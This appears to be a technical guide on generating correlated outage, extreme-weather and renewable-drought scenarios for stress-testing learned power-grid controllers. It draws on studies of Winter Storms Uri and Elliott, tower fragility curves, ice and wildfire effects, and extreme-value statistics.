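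Each branch gets an imaginary safety margin, which varies according to a normal distribution. The branch fails when its margin drops below zero, and the spread of the distribution makes this happen exactly as often as the branch's outage rate requires. The margins of branches i and j have the correlation

ρ_ij = ρ₀ × e^(−d_ij / L)

where d_ij is the distance between the branches, ρ₀ is the correlation at distance zero, and L is the distance over which it falls to 37 percent of that. The chance that several branches fail together is the probability that all their margins are below zero at once.

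Even a weak correlation between outages makes rare simultaneous outages much more likely. Clarfeld and colleagues assume that each branch is out for 0.9158 hours a year. At that rate, a correlation of 0.15 makes the loss of a given pair about 8 times as likely as it would be if outages were independent. The loss of a given triple becomes about 240 times as likely if every pair in it has this correlation.

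They applied the method to the Polish grid model and to a synthetic grid of the western United States with 12,706 branches. They used the Random Chemistry algorithm and a DC cascade simulator to search for minimal sets of outages that cause the loss of at least 5 percent of the load. In the Polish model, 540 of the 4.19 million pairs of outages and an estimated 64,000 triples cause such a loss. The risk of a set is its probability times the megawatts lost, and the total risk is the sum over all sets.

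At the strongest correlation tested (ρ₀ = 0.15 and L = 300 km), the total risk in the Polish model is 5.8 times as high as under independence. The paper calls this a 582 percent increase, but that figure is the ratio, and the increase is 482 percent. On the western grid, the risk is 4.3 to 4.6 times as high as under independence. Both calculations use the same dangerous sets and resulting blackouts, and only the probabilities differ.

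Triple outages account for less than 1 percent of the risk in the Polish model if outages are independent, and about 9 percent under the strongest correlation. On the western grid, their share rises from 3–5 percent to 16–24 percent. The share would rise further if dangerous triples were as compact as dangerous pairs, but in the Polish model the median distance between branches is 122 km for triples and 76 km for pairs. Testers who stop at N-2 because they consider triple outages too improbable are therefore assuming that outages are independent.

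The exact figures are not very reliable. Nobody has published the coordinates of the Polish grid model, so Clarfeld and colleagues drew the network with a layout program and scaled the drawing to the size of Poland. They gave every branch the same outage rate, and they chose the correlations instead of estimating them from data.

The Bonneville records suggest that outages cluster much more strongly at short range than the copula model implies. In the records, two branches at the same substation are roughly a thousand times as likely to fail together as a given pair on opposite sides of the network. In the copula model, even two branches at distance zero gain only a factor of 8. The comparison is loose, since the grids differ and one study counts outages that start in the same minute while the other counts outages that overlap. Still, the copula model's correlation fades over hundreds of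 kilometres, which resembles the effect of a storm more than that of a stuck breaker, so a tester who wants to cover both kinds of event needs both models.

### Power plants in the cold

For generators, the usual input is a forced outage rate, the share of time lost to unplanned failures. One common version is

(hours fully out + equivalent hours partly out) / hours in the period

A plant that was out for 300 hours in a year and ran at half capacity for another 276 has lost the equivalent of 438 full hours (300 + 138) out of 8,760, or 5 percent. Planners traditionally average five years of such data and assume that the plant fails with the resulting probability in every hour, regardless of the weather or the state of other plants.

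Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019), in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, replaced the constant with two probabilities per plant that change from hour to hour. One is the chance that a working plant keeps working for the next hour, and the other is the chance that a failed plant stays down. Both have the form

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a weighted sum of terms for heat, cold and demand, with weights fitted to the plant's own history.

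Suppose that s for a working plant is 7 in mild weather and 5 in severe cold. Its chance of failing in the next hour then rises from 0.09 to 0.67 percent. If a failed plant has a 2 percent chance of returning in any hour, the share of time it is unavailable settles at 0.09 / (0.09 + 2) = 4 percent in mild weather and 0.67 / (0.67 + 2) = 25 percent if the cold persists. This share rises together for plants at the same temperature, so the model produces correlated outages without any direct link between plants.

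Murphy and colleagues used 23 years of data on 1,845 generators in the PJM region and fitted models to the 1,111 that had enough recorded failures and recoveries. Gas and diesel plants were especially unreliable in extreme cold, and nuclear plants in extreme heat. In a test on data from 2016–2018, which they had left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual weekly outages was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the traditional method.

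The model predicted too few outages during Hurricane Sandy and the polar vortex of January 2014. On 7 January 2014, 22 percent of PJM's capacity was unavailable, according to slides on the website of the US National Academies. Many plants had run out of fuel, and the model has no variable for fuel.

PJM no longer relies on a constant outage rate. According to *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM* (Graf, 2025), it combines weather data since 1993 with plant performance data since 2012, resampled from periods of similar temperature. Resampling is useful for testing controllers because drawing the whole fleet's outages from the same past hour preserves any correlation among them, even one nobody has explained. But the test then can't include an hour worse than the worst one in the sample.

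### Uri and Elliott

Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas and the south-central United States in February 2021, shows how large such outages can get. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by NERC and the US federal energy regulator FERC, reports that the Texas operator ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out for more than two days, nearly half of its record winter peak demand. Across the affected area, operators disconnected 23,418 MW of demand, most of it in Texas. FERC's preliminary count for the area was 4,124 outages, output reductions or failed starts at 1,045 generating units.

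The inquiry blamed plants that were not ready for the cold and a collapse in gas production that left others without fuel.

When Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States in December 2022, 1,702 generating units had 3,565 unplanned outages, reductions or failed starts, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). At the worst moment, 90,500 MW was lost this way. Including plants that were already out before the storm, more than 127,000 MW was unavailable, or 18 percent of the expected capacity. Operators cut power to more than 5,400 MW of customer demand. Mechanical and electrical faults accounted for 41 percent of the outages, freezing for 31 percent and fuel for 24 percent. The mechanical and electrical faults became more frequent as temperatures fell, so the cold probably caused many of those too.

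A month before Elliott, NERC published a worst case for that winter, which it built by adding up scenarios for extreme plant outages, low wind and gas shortages. The actual loss exceeded it by 32,500 MW, or about a third, even though the hazard was familiar and NERC had decades of data. Testers who invent their own extremes should expect to underestimate them too, and should therefore include some cases that look implausibly bad.

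Equipment ratings can also be an unreliable guide to when plants will fail. During Winter Storm Elliott, over 75 percent of the units that failed from freezing did so at temperatures above their documented minimum. Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes a figure of 81 percent for Winter Storm Uri. A simulation that switches each plant off at its documented limit would miss most of these failures.

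The storm also reduced the emergency power that utilities could get from their neighbours. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large public utility, had arranged such imports, but a transmission limit forced PJM to reduce its share. That evening PJM cut a 400 MW delivery to Kentucky as its own plants failed. TVA then supplied Kentucky until it had to stop as well. If a test removes 20 percent of a region's plants but leaves imports and reserve plants at full strength, a controller can pass with redispatch orders that would have been impossible to carry out in the real event.

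Outages on this scale don't always lead to blackouts. NERC reports that unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 MW in January 2025 without any forced disconnection of customers. FERC found outages of comparable size in storms Fern and Gianna in early 2026, again without major disruption, and credited better preparation, new cold-weather standards and emergency orders. Power Magazine reported that NERC's chief executive nevertheless called Fern a near miss. If plants have become hardier, outage rates from before 2021 are too high for today's fleet, but nobody can tell by how much until there is another storm as cold as Uri.

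### One gas supply, 37 plants

Unlike cold, a fuel interruption can remove a whole group of plants at once, for as long as the repair takes. *Fast Reassessment of Prolonged Electricity Shortages under Shared Fuel Interruptions* (Urgun, 2026) models interruptions that start at random times and have random durations. During each interruption, all 37 gas-fired units in a standard test grid are unavailable, a loss of 5,035 MW. In the main comparison, demand is 20 percent above the grid's usual level.

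Urgun compares two kinds of interruption. On average, each occurs once in ten years and lasts 39 hours. The first kind always lasts 36 or 42 hours. The second usually lasts 12 or 36 hours, but one in eight lasts 144. Both lead to an expected 14.5 hours of shortage a year and the same expected energy shortfall. But the expected time spent in shortages of at least 48 hours is about a hundred times higher for the second kind, at 0.398 hours a year compared with 0.004.

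A contingency entry for a fuel failure needs a list of plants and a distribution of durations, not just an average duration.

Urgun's method is fast because it simulates each hour only twice, once with the gas plants and once without. It then calculates how many additional hours of long shortage a single interruption of each possible duration would cause. To evaluate a new scenario, it averages these numbers over the durations and multiplies the result by the frequency of interruptions. If an error bound shows that overlapping interruptions make this shortcut too inaccurate, the program does the exact calculation instead. Where the shortcut was accurate enough, it was typically more than 200 times faster.

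The shortcut won't work for most tests of learned controllers. It requires that nothing done in one hour affects the next, which rules out batteries, plants that take time to start, and a controller that leaves a line open. A closed-loop test has to simulate the whole interruption.

Urgun also assumes that interruptions are independent of demand and weather, and leaves cold spells for future work. During winter storms Uri and Elliott, gas ran short just when demand was highest and other plants were freezing. A tester who placed fuel failures at random times of the year would mostly test mild days, when the grid can best withstand them.

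### Inverters and data centres that react to the same dip

Solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which are power electronics controlled by software. Many plants use the same inverter models with similar settings. A short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area for a fraction of a second, and every inverter not set to tolerate the dip may cut its output at the same time.

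Suppose a region has 20 solar plants of 50 MW each, and each plant has a 2 percent chance of tripping after a given fault. If they trip independently, the expected loss is 20 MW, and losing more than 150 MW is very unlikely. If a shared faulty setting makes them all trip together, the expected loss is still 20 MW, but the region loses nothing in 98 percent of cases and all 1,000 MW in the other 2 percent.

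Outages with a shared cause have happened repeatedly. In a June 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, solar plants lost 1,711 MW of output after a single fault, according to NERC's report. Plants that disconnected because of high voltage also contributed to the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

A single fault can also cause data centres to disconnect together, which removes load rather than generation. A NERC incident review published in January 2025 describes a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States in July 2024. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line while the fault was still there, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched to its own backup supply. Some backup systems count dips and stay disconnected from the grid after several within a minute, so each attempt to restore the line made the loss of load more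 likely. Frequency and voltage both rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

A simulator limited to steady power flow cannot produce either event by itself. The tester has to calculate separately how far the voltage falls for a fault at each location, then remove the plants or loads that would disconnect in response. The resulting contingency removes one line and perhaps 1,500 MW of demand in the same step. Training only on line outages does not expose a controller to such cases, and its usual response to a lost line may be wrong when the main problem is too much generation.

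### Writing shared causes into a contingency set

An ordinary N-k entry is just a list of components. An entry for a shared cause also needs a trigger, a duration and a probability:

| Cause | What the test removes | When and for how long | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure inside a substation | Two or three lines that meet there | Any hour, until repair or switching | Motif frequencies in outage records |
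| Shared transformer | All the generating units behind it | Any hour, until repair | Transformer outage rate |
| Extreme cold | Plants drawn at the hour's outage rates, plus some imports | During the cold and until the plants recover | Temperature-dependent failure models |
| Gas interruption | Every plant on the same supply | Mostly in cold weather, for a drawn duration | Fuel records where they exist, otherwise an assumption |
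| Inverter settings | Every plant with the setting inside the voltage dip | At a fault, until the plants restart | Fault rate and a map of dips |
| Data-centre backup supply | Load inside the dip | After one or more dips, until reconnection | Fault rate and the operators' settings |

Dison gives the example of the shared transformer in *Resource Accreditation Considering Correlated Outages*, and notes that most adequacy studies draw the state of each plant independently.

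Combining these entries in one scenario distribution risks double counting. The Bonneville frequencies already include the double outages that storms caused in those years, so adding a separate storm model at full strength counts those outages twice and makes the failure probability too high. The tester can avoid this by removing storm-related events from the records before computing the frequencies, if the records give causes. Events involving inverter settings and data centres have so few records that their probability is largely a matter of judgment. Reporting the controller's failure rate separately for each of these causes is more honest than including a guessed probability in a single total.

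## Turning storms, ice and wildfire into outage scenarios

Few grids have records of many severe hurricanes, but engineers know a good deal about how wind pushes on a tower, and testers can use this knowledge to generate outages that nobody has recorded. They start with a hazard field, which gives the storm's intensity at every place and time. They look up the intensity at each tower or span (the stretch of wire between two towers), convert it into a failure probability, draw the damage at random and add repair times. The result is a timed list of outages. Mack, Reynolds and colleagues, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, generate hurricane damage scenarios for transmission grids in this way. Each list covers only the effects of a given storm, so testers have to get the chance of such a storm from climate data.

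### From wind speed to damage

A fragility curve gives the probability that a component fails as a function of hazard intensity. For towers, engineers usually choose a lognormal curve:

P(failure at wind speed v) = Φ(ln(v/θ) / β)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The parameter θ is the median strength, the wind speed at which half of the towers fail. The parameter β describes how much strength varies from tower to tower. About two thirds of the towers have strengths between θe^(−β) and θe^β.

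With θ = 60 m/s and β = 0.2, that range is 49 to 73 m/s. The failure probability is 50 percent at 60 m/s, 18 percent at 50 m/s and 2 percent at 40 m/s. If β is 0.1 instead, a 40 m/s wind brings down about one tower in 40,000. The predicted damage in moderate storms therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate.

A simple way to sample damage is to draw one strength for each tower and let the tower fail when the wind first exceeds it. Drawing a new random number at every time step overestimates the damage. If the curve gives a 1 percent chance of failure and the wind holds for an hour, twelve independent draws at five-minute intervals raise that chance to 11 percent. In *The Risk of Cascading Failures in Electrical Grids Triggered by Extreme Weather*, Stürmer, Plietzsch and Anvari (2021) drew new numbers at each step, so their damage depends on the step length. In a later study,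 they and several colleagues replaced the probability with an hourly failure rate, which largely solves the problem.

### A line of 100 towers

One fallen tower is enough to disconnect a line. Dikshit, Dobson and Alipour (2024) report in *Cascading structural failures of towers in an electric power transmission line* that Hurricane Ida left more than a million customers without power in 2021, mostly because of a single tower.

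Suppose a line has 100 towers, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given storm. If they fail independently, the line fails with probability

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

If the towers are fully dependent, they all stand or all fall together, and the line fails with probability 1 percent. Towers on one line often share a design, a builder and an age, so the truth lies somewhere in between. If half of the variance in log strength is common to all the towers, the line fails about 23 percent of the time. (The calculation is the same as for the copula in the previous section.)

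Assuming that towers fail independently causes a larger error when their failure probabilities have already been averaged over storms. Dikshit and colleagues combine a fragility curve with the yearly maximum hurricane winds at Miami Beach and calculate that a tower has an 8 percent chance of failing each year. Their example line has 23 ordinary towers between two stronger anchor towers, and treating the towers as independent implies that at least one falls in 85 percent of years. But the same hurricanes hit all the towers on a line, so the failures should be concentrated in fewer years. A tester should therefore draw a storm first and then draw the damage it causes.

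The 8 percent is also implausibly high, since it amounts to four collapses per tower over a 50-year life. The tower design came from the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest, so the example shows how the method works but not how often lines in Florida fail.

The main contribution of Dikshit and colleagues is a model of how a falling tower brings down the towers next to it. When a tower falls, the wires pull unevenly on the adjacent towers, which raises their yearly failure probability from 8 to 15 percent. This adds an average of 0.6 fallen towers a year. The additional falls lengthen the repair but don't affect whether the line is out, because the first fall already causes the outage.

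### Hurricanes and windstorms

Full weather simulations of hurricanes are slow, so many testers use a formula for the wind around the storm's centre. In a simple form of the Holland model, the wind speed at distance r is

v(r) = v_max × √((R/r)^B × e^(1 − (R/r)^B))

where v_max is the maximum wind speed, R is the distance at which it occurs, and B sets how sharply the wind peaks there. With v_max = 50 m/s, R = 40 km and B = 1.5, the wind 120 km from the centre is 33 m/s. Moving the centre along a recorded track gives the wind at every tower over time.

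Stürmer, Plietzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting the Texas power grid from tropical cyclones*, used a Holland model to recreate seven past storms in five-minute steps. Their grid is a synthetic model of Texas with 2,000 nodes, because the real layout is confidential. They divided each overhead line into 161-metre segments, the average distance between towers, and gave each segment the failure rate

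r = 0.002 per hour × (wind force / breaking force)

A 50 km line has about 310 segments. When the force on each segment is half its breaking force, each fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, so the line has a 27 percent chance of failing within an hour.

After each loss, the program computes a DC power flow, disconnects overloaded lines and rebalances generation and demand. In 10,000 runs per storm, the lost load fell into separate clusters rather than simply growing with the damage. The worst cluster was at 20 to 30 GW out of 67 GW of demand. The large losses came in one or a few steps, when Houston or the northwest of the grid disconnected. Hurricanes Harvey and Hanna could black out the northwest without reaching it. In the 2021 study, which covered only Hurricane Ike, the most probable outcome was a loss of about 33 percent of supply, and the worst of 10,000 runs lost 81 percent.

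The order of the failures matters a lot. Stürmer and colleagues compared their step-by-step method with a static one that removes all damaged lines at once. The two methods' lists of the 20 most critical lines had only six in common. Protecting all 20 lines on the step-by-step list made the largest outages 5 to 20 times less likely, while protecting lines on the static list stopped helping after the first six to ten.

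The order matters even more for a controller, because a controller can act between failures. Suppose a storm takes down two lines of the three-line grid 75 minutes apart. Power plants in the city then have 75 minutes to raise their output before the second loss. A test that removes both lines at once gives them no time. The Texas simulation would have a similar flaw if used to test a controller, because it disconnects overloaded lines immediately. A closed-loop version would need realistic protection delays.

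Research on Great Britain has used a much smaller grid model. Panteli, Pickering and colleagues, in *Power System Resilience to Extreme Weather* (2017), moved a weather front across a reduced version of the British network to find which parts to reinforce. *Operational resilience assessment of power systems under extreme weather and loading conditions* uses a 29-node version and makes each line's failure probability depend on its loading as well as the wind. A learned controller's actions change the loading, so the tester cannot fix the outage list in advance. The tester can still draw each line's strength beforehand and check at every step whether wind and loading together exceed it.

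Thunderstorm gusts are too local for the Texas study's wind field, which has cells about 11 km wide. *A Deep Learning-Based Method for Power System Resilience Evaluation* (2025) instead places a random point in each substation's service area and draws its wind speed from a distribution, which for gusts is based on thunderstorms in Wayne County, Michigan. It then interpolates between the points and uses the wind speed at each line's midpoint. Using the midpoint is reasonable for short distribution lines, but on a 50 km transmission line a gust could hit a tower and miss the midpoint.

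### Repair times and the finished list

Dikshit and colleagues take average repair times from Panteli and colleagues: 150 hours for a tower, 10 for a conductor and 5 for an insulator. They combine these into a weighted average of 40 hours. If F towers have fallen, they multiply this average by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/F, since the crews and equipment from the first repair are already there. Five fallen towers therefore take 91 hours instead of 200. But hardly any repair takes 40 hours, so it is better to sample the damage type first and then use its repair time.

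Repairs also have to wait for the weather. In *Graph-based Simulation Framework for Power Resilience Estimation and Enhancement* (2024), crews set out only after the storm has passed. If a storm over the three-line grid ends at noon on Monday and each line has its own crew, the list might look like this:

| Component | Damage | Goes out | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Broken conductor | Monday 02:10 | Monday 22:00 |
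| Line 2 | Collapsed tower | Monday 03:25 | Sunday 18:00 |

The simulator applies the list, while the controller should receive at most a weather forecast and then each outage as it happens. The grid runs on two lines for almost six days after the first repair, and losing either would overload the other, so a test that stops when the wind drops would miss most of the time at risk.

### Ice that adds weight and catches wind

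Freezing rain coats a conductor with ice. Rain of depth P falls on a width equal to the conductor's diameter d, but the water spreads around the circumference, πd. Since ice has about 0.9 times the density of water, the thickness is roughly

t = P / (0.9π)

if all the water freezes in place and there is no wind. A 15 mm layer therefore takes about 42 mm of rain. Wind drives more drops onto the conductor from the side, so the ice grows faster.

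The line that Dikshit and colleagues studied has a conductor 25 mm thick that weighs 2.67 kg per metre. A 15 mm layer of ice adds about 1.7 kg per metre, or 64 percent. It also increases the diameter to 55 mm, so if the drag coefficient doesn't change, wind at the same speed pushes 2.2 times as hard. A 30 m/s wind then pushes on the wire as hard as a 44 m/s wind would on bare wire. A tester who samples wind damage and ice damage separately will miss this combined effect.

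In 2005, wet snow built up on power lines in strong wind and brought down 82 high-voltage towers in the Münsterland region of Germany, leaving more than 250,000 people without power for four to six days (Karagiannakis, Panteli and Argyroudis, 2025, *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks*). The grid company called the event a black swan. A forensic analysis attributed the collapse to excessive ice and wind loads and to towers that had lost some of their strength.

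For such events, the fragility curve becomes a surface that gives a failure probability for each pair of ice thickness and wind speed. Karagiannakis and colleagues found few models of this kind. One ice model in their review uses only thickness, with an exponential curve and a threshold of 15 mm. The hazard field must also keep track of accumulated ice, because ice stays on the wires after the rain stops and the wind may pick up hours later.

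### Wildfire, which can weaken a line without breaking it

Hot, smoky air insulates less well than clean, cool air, so current can jump between conductors or to the ground. Protection equipment then disconnects the line. The line is often undamaged and can return to service soon, but it may trip again while the smoke persists. A wildfire scenario should include repeated short outages, perhaps on several lines in the same corridor.

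Heat also reduces how much current a line can carry. The heat produced in a line grows with the square of the current, while cooling is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the conductor and the air. If the conductor may reach 75°C and the air warms from 35 to 55°C, the permitted current falls to √(20/40) = 0.71 of its earlier value. On the three-line grid, each limit would drop from 160 to 113 MW. All three lines could still carry their 100 MW, but after the loss of one, the other two would carry 150 MW each. A controller that still used the old limit would calculate a loading of 94 percent when the true loading was 133 percent. No list of outages can test how a controller performs when the limits change and it may not have the new values.

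Utilities also switch off power lines to keep them from starting fires. In October 2019, a California utility cut power to around 2.5 million people because heat and wind were forecast. Karagiannakis and colleagues report that restoring power in every region took over a month, largely because the utility had so much equipment to inspect. In a simulation, the controller can be given hours of notice before such a shutoff, but the shutoff removes many lines at once, and they can't return as soon as the wind drops.

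Fragility models for fire are less developed than those for wind. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists wildfire as a hazard with published fragility functions for electricity or water infrastructure. Karagiannakis and colleagues, who looked only at the power grid, name wildfire among the hazards that need more research.

### Where the curves come from

Structural analysis can produce a curve without waiting for storms. Dikshit and colleagues built a computer model of a 500 kV tower with its wires and insulators, and simulated 100 random wind histories at each of several mean speeds up to 100 m/s. They checked the tower model against a laboratory test in which Bonneville loaded a real tower until it failed. Such a test is good evidence about one design in new condition, but corrosion can reduce a tower's wind resistance by up to 20 percent over 25 years, according to one study in the review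 by Karagiannakis and colleagues. Differences between designs can be larger. In the same heavy rain, one type of tower collapsed at 24 m/s and another only above 42 m/s.

Expert judgement can fill gaps in the data, but its biases are hard to control.

Curves fitted to outage records include effects that a structural model may leave out, such as falling trees. After Cyclone Fani struck the Indian state of Odisha in 2019, *Cyclone preparedness strategies for regional power transmission systems in data-scarce coastal regions* (2021) sorted 41,814 towers into 30 groups by gust speed and fitted a lognormal curve to the share that collapsed in each group. Only 87 towers (0.2 percent) collapsed. *Fragility curves for power transmission towers in Odisha, India* (2021) calls the reliance on a single cyclone a major limitation. If the wind estimates for that storm were 10 percent too high, the curve's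 median, θ, would also be 10 percent too high, and data from more towers would not correct it.

Ian Dobson's group at Iowa State University has worked with everyday outage records, which cover many storms but few extreme ones. *Topology and Voltage Aware Fragility and Data-Driven Risk Modeling of Distribution Feeders* (Adhikari, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), a joint study with that group, uses outages from 2016 to 2024 in two parts of Massachusetts. The outage rate, calculated as the number of outages at each wind speed divided by the hours at that speed, rises faster above about 28 mph (12.5 m/s). In the city of Worcester, side branches of the local network had 0.033 outages an hour at 25 mph and 0.15 at 45 mph. Randomly deleting a tenth of the outages changed the curves of outage rate against wind speed by at most 13 percent.

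These rates are for whole areas, and *Towards using utility data to quantify how investments would have increased* (2023) warns against using an area's outage rate as a component's fragility curve. The Massachusetts data also describe local distribution networks, whose poles and wires differ a lot from transmission towers. Transmission data are harder to interpret because a single fault on a meshed network shouldn't interrupt anyone's supply (Murray, 2014, *Wind Related Faults on the GB Transmission Network*).

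### Checking the damage against real storms

The Texas simulations reproduce the power outages reported for the seven storms, but Stürmer and colleagues chose the failure rate to match those reports. The agreement is therefore a calibration, not an independent test. It provides some evidence that one failure rate works for all seven storms, but the predicted outages for a single storm range so widely that the reported figure could hardly fall outside them.

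The fitted rate of 0.002 per hour is implausibly low. At that rate, a segment would withstand its own breaking force for an average of 500 hours, or about three weeks. The fitted value must be compensating for errors elsewhere in the model, which may work for storms like those seven but fail for a stronger one.

The 2021 study's simulations of Hurricane Ike produce an average of 189 wind-induced failures, while the real storm destroyed around 100 high-voltage towers. The simulated damage may therefore be nearly double the actual damage, but this comparison is rough because lines can also fail without losing a tower. A better test would fit the model to six storms and predict the damage from the seventh, line by line. That requires the real grid layout and damage records, which usually only the utility has.

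### Storm scenarios for learned controllers

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned controllers, simulates a month of operation in five-minute steps, with scheduled maintenance and random line disconnections. A disconnected line cannot be reconnected for several steps. A collapsed tower would keep a line out for about 1,800 steps, and nearby lines would probably be out too. A controller could do well on this benchmark by waiting for lines to come back, but that would not work after a hurricane.

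Work on learned controllers for local distribution networks addresses extreme events more directly. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026), for example, cites them as a reason to train a controller that reroutes power and sheds load after line failures. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a learned transmission controller on outages from a hazard model. The experiment looks feasible, since software exists for both the hazard model and the controller, and Stürmer and colleagues have published their code.

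### Beyond the strongest recorded wind

Fragility curves have the least data behind them at the intensities that matter most. Adhikari and colleagues report outage rates for winds up to 45 mph, and the confidence intervals are already widening near that speed. The winds that destroyed hundreds of miles of transmission lines in Louisiana in 2021 reached 150 mph, according to Washington State University's *Researchers get a better picture of power failures during extreme wind events* (2026).

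Extending a fitted curve that far can give absurd results. *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) fits the number of outages in two wind zones with exponential functions of the wind speed x in m/s:

Zone 0: 0.0002 × e^(0.3675x)
Zone 1: 2.9214 × e^(0.1058x)

At 28 m/s, the formulas give about 6 outages in zone 0 and 56 in zone 1. At 40 m/s, they give 484 in zone 0 and 201 in zone 1. At 60 m/s, they give about 750,000 in zone 0, which is probably more than the number of components that could fail, and about 1,700 in zone 1.

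Structural models cannot produce more failures than there are towers, but their results also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. In the Texas model, the force grows with the square of the wind speed, so doubling the wind from 30 to 60 m/s quadruples the failure rate. In the lognormal example with θ = 60 m/s and β = 0.2, the same change multiplies the failure probability by about 1,900. Data from moderate storms may not show which shape is right.

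Testers should run the same storm with several plausible fragility curves and report the controller's failure rate for each. If the controller fails even with the mildest curve, the problem is probably real. If it passes with the mildest and fails with the others, the result depends on tower strengths that nobody has measured, and more simulations with the same curves won't show which result is right.

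## Load, wind and solar series that contain extremes

A grid can run short of power even when no component breaks. Cold weather raises demand, and if there is little wind at the same time, a controller has few good options even before the first outage. To test a learned controller under such conditions, testers need time series of load, wind and solar output. They usually build these from weather years, which are years of consistent hourly weather together with the demand and the wind and solar output it implies.

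Historical weather years often lack the worst conditions. An event that occurs once in 50 years on average has a 2 percent chance each year, so the probability that 40 years of data don't contain it is

0.98^40 = 45 percent.

For a 1-in-200-year event, the probability is 82 percent.

### Extrapolating from the record

The T-year return level is the value that a quantity exceeds once in T years on average. To estimate it, statisticians pick a high threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the peaks above it:

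P(a peak exceeds u by more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how large the exceedances typically are, and the shape ξ describes the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law and has no upper limit. If ξ is negative, nothing can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). With λ peaks above the threshold per year, the return level is

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1), or u + σ × ln(λT) if ξ = 0.

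Take a region's residual load, which is demand minus renewable output. Suppose it peaks above 50 GW twice a year, and a fit to 40 years of data (80 peaks) gives σ = 3 GW and ξ = 0. The standard formulas for the errors of such a fit give roughly these intervals:

| Return period | Return level | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 59 GW | 57 to 61 GW |
| 50 years | 64 GW | 59 to 69 GW |
| 500 years | 71 GW | 59 to 83 GW |

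The 500-year level could be as low as the 10-year estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shape parameter ξ, which has a standard error of about 0.11. It is hard to distinguish ξ = −0.2, which implies a maximum of 65 GW, from ξ = +0.2, which implies no maximum, with only eighty peaks.

For yearly maxima, statisticians use the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a close relative of the generalised Pareto. It too has a finite upper bound when its shape parameter is negative, as *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) points out. Temperatures in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave went well above the bounds that earlier records implied, as Risser, Mahesh and colleagues report in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026).

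A return level is also only one number, but to run a closed-loop test, testers need weather data for every substation over the whole week around the peak.

### Weather years from reanalysis

The longest consistent weather records come from reanalysis, in which a weather model reconstructs the past atmosphere from observations. The ERA5 reanalysis gives hourly weather in cells about 25 km wide. Karkossa, Grochowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?*, used 85 years of ERA5 data (1941–2025) to calculate wind and solar output in 33 European countries.

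The extra decades matter. To design a net-zero European power system, Karkossa and colleagues used five critical weather years from an earlier study: 1941/42, 1962/63, 1965/66, 1996/97 and 2010/11. An older version of the standard European dataset covers only 1982–2016, according to *Evaluation of 'Dunkelflaute' event detection methods considering grid operators' needs* (2024), and therefore lacks three of the five. (*Dunkelflaute* is German for a dark, windless spell.)

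Karkossa and colleagues define a wind or solar drought as a period of at least a day with output below the 5th percentile for the time of year. They varied the bias correction, the turbines, the plant locations and several other assumptions. These changes had little effect on the frequency of droughts, partly because the threshold is a percentile of each variant's own output. But they did affect how much power the plants delivered during a drought, which shifted the capacity Europe would need by up to 480 GW, about as much as the difference between the critical weather years.

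ERA5 underestimates wind speeds in southern Europe. Correcting this bias raised the average output of onshore wind in Spain and Italy by about 8 percent of installed capacity and brought it closer to reported values. In Denmark and Germany, the uncorrected output was already too high, and the same correction increased the error.

How wind speeds are corrected matters most on calm days. Below a turbine's maximum output, wind power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed. Suppose a reanalysis underestimates wind speed by 10 percent on average but is right on calm days. Dividing every speed by 0.9 fixes the average but gives the calm days 37 percent too much power, so wind droughts become too mild. Quantile mapping avoids this by correcting low, medium and high speeds separately. In parts of Spain and Italy, it lowers the low speeds and raises the high ones, which no constant factor can do.

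### Climate projections

Reanalysis describes past weather in a climate that has since warmed. The Pan-European Climate Database, which Europe's transmission operators share, now also includes climate projections. *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems* (Dubus, Troccoli and colleagues, 2026) describes version 4.2, which combines ERA5 with six global climate models up to 2100, each under four emission scenarios. This version has hourly wind, solar irradiance and temperature on a 25 km grid, but gives wind and solar power only as regional or national totals.

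Dubus and colleagues correct each weather variable in the database separately and rely on the climate models to keep the variables consistent with each other. If a model has too few days that are both cold and calm, the correction won't add them. Dubus and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion from weather to power favours generality over accuracy in each country. This version doesn't include electricity demand, so testers have to calculate it from the temperatures.

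Few simulators can process so many years. *Bridging the climate to energy data gap* (2026) starts with 180 climate years (six models with 30 years each) and selects a representative subset. Such a subset may suit a cost study, but it can omit the extreme years a stress test needs. Ten years drawn at random would have only a 6 percent chance of including the worst of the 180. A tester should include the worst years deliberately and give each its true weight of 1/180.

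Global climate models often provide only daily averages, which distort estimates of wind power because power depends on the cube of wind speed. If the wind blows at 4 m/s for half the day and 12 m/s for the other half, the average speed is 8 m/s. The cube of 8 is 512, but the average of the two cubes is 896, so the daily average understates the energy by 43 percent. *Quantifying Climate Change Impacts on Renewable Energy Generation* (2024) warns of such errors and uses a diffusion model to restore the hourly detail.

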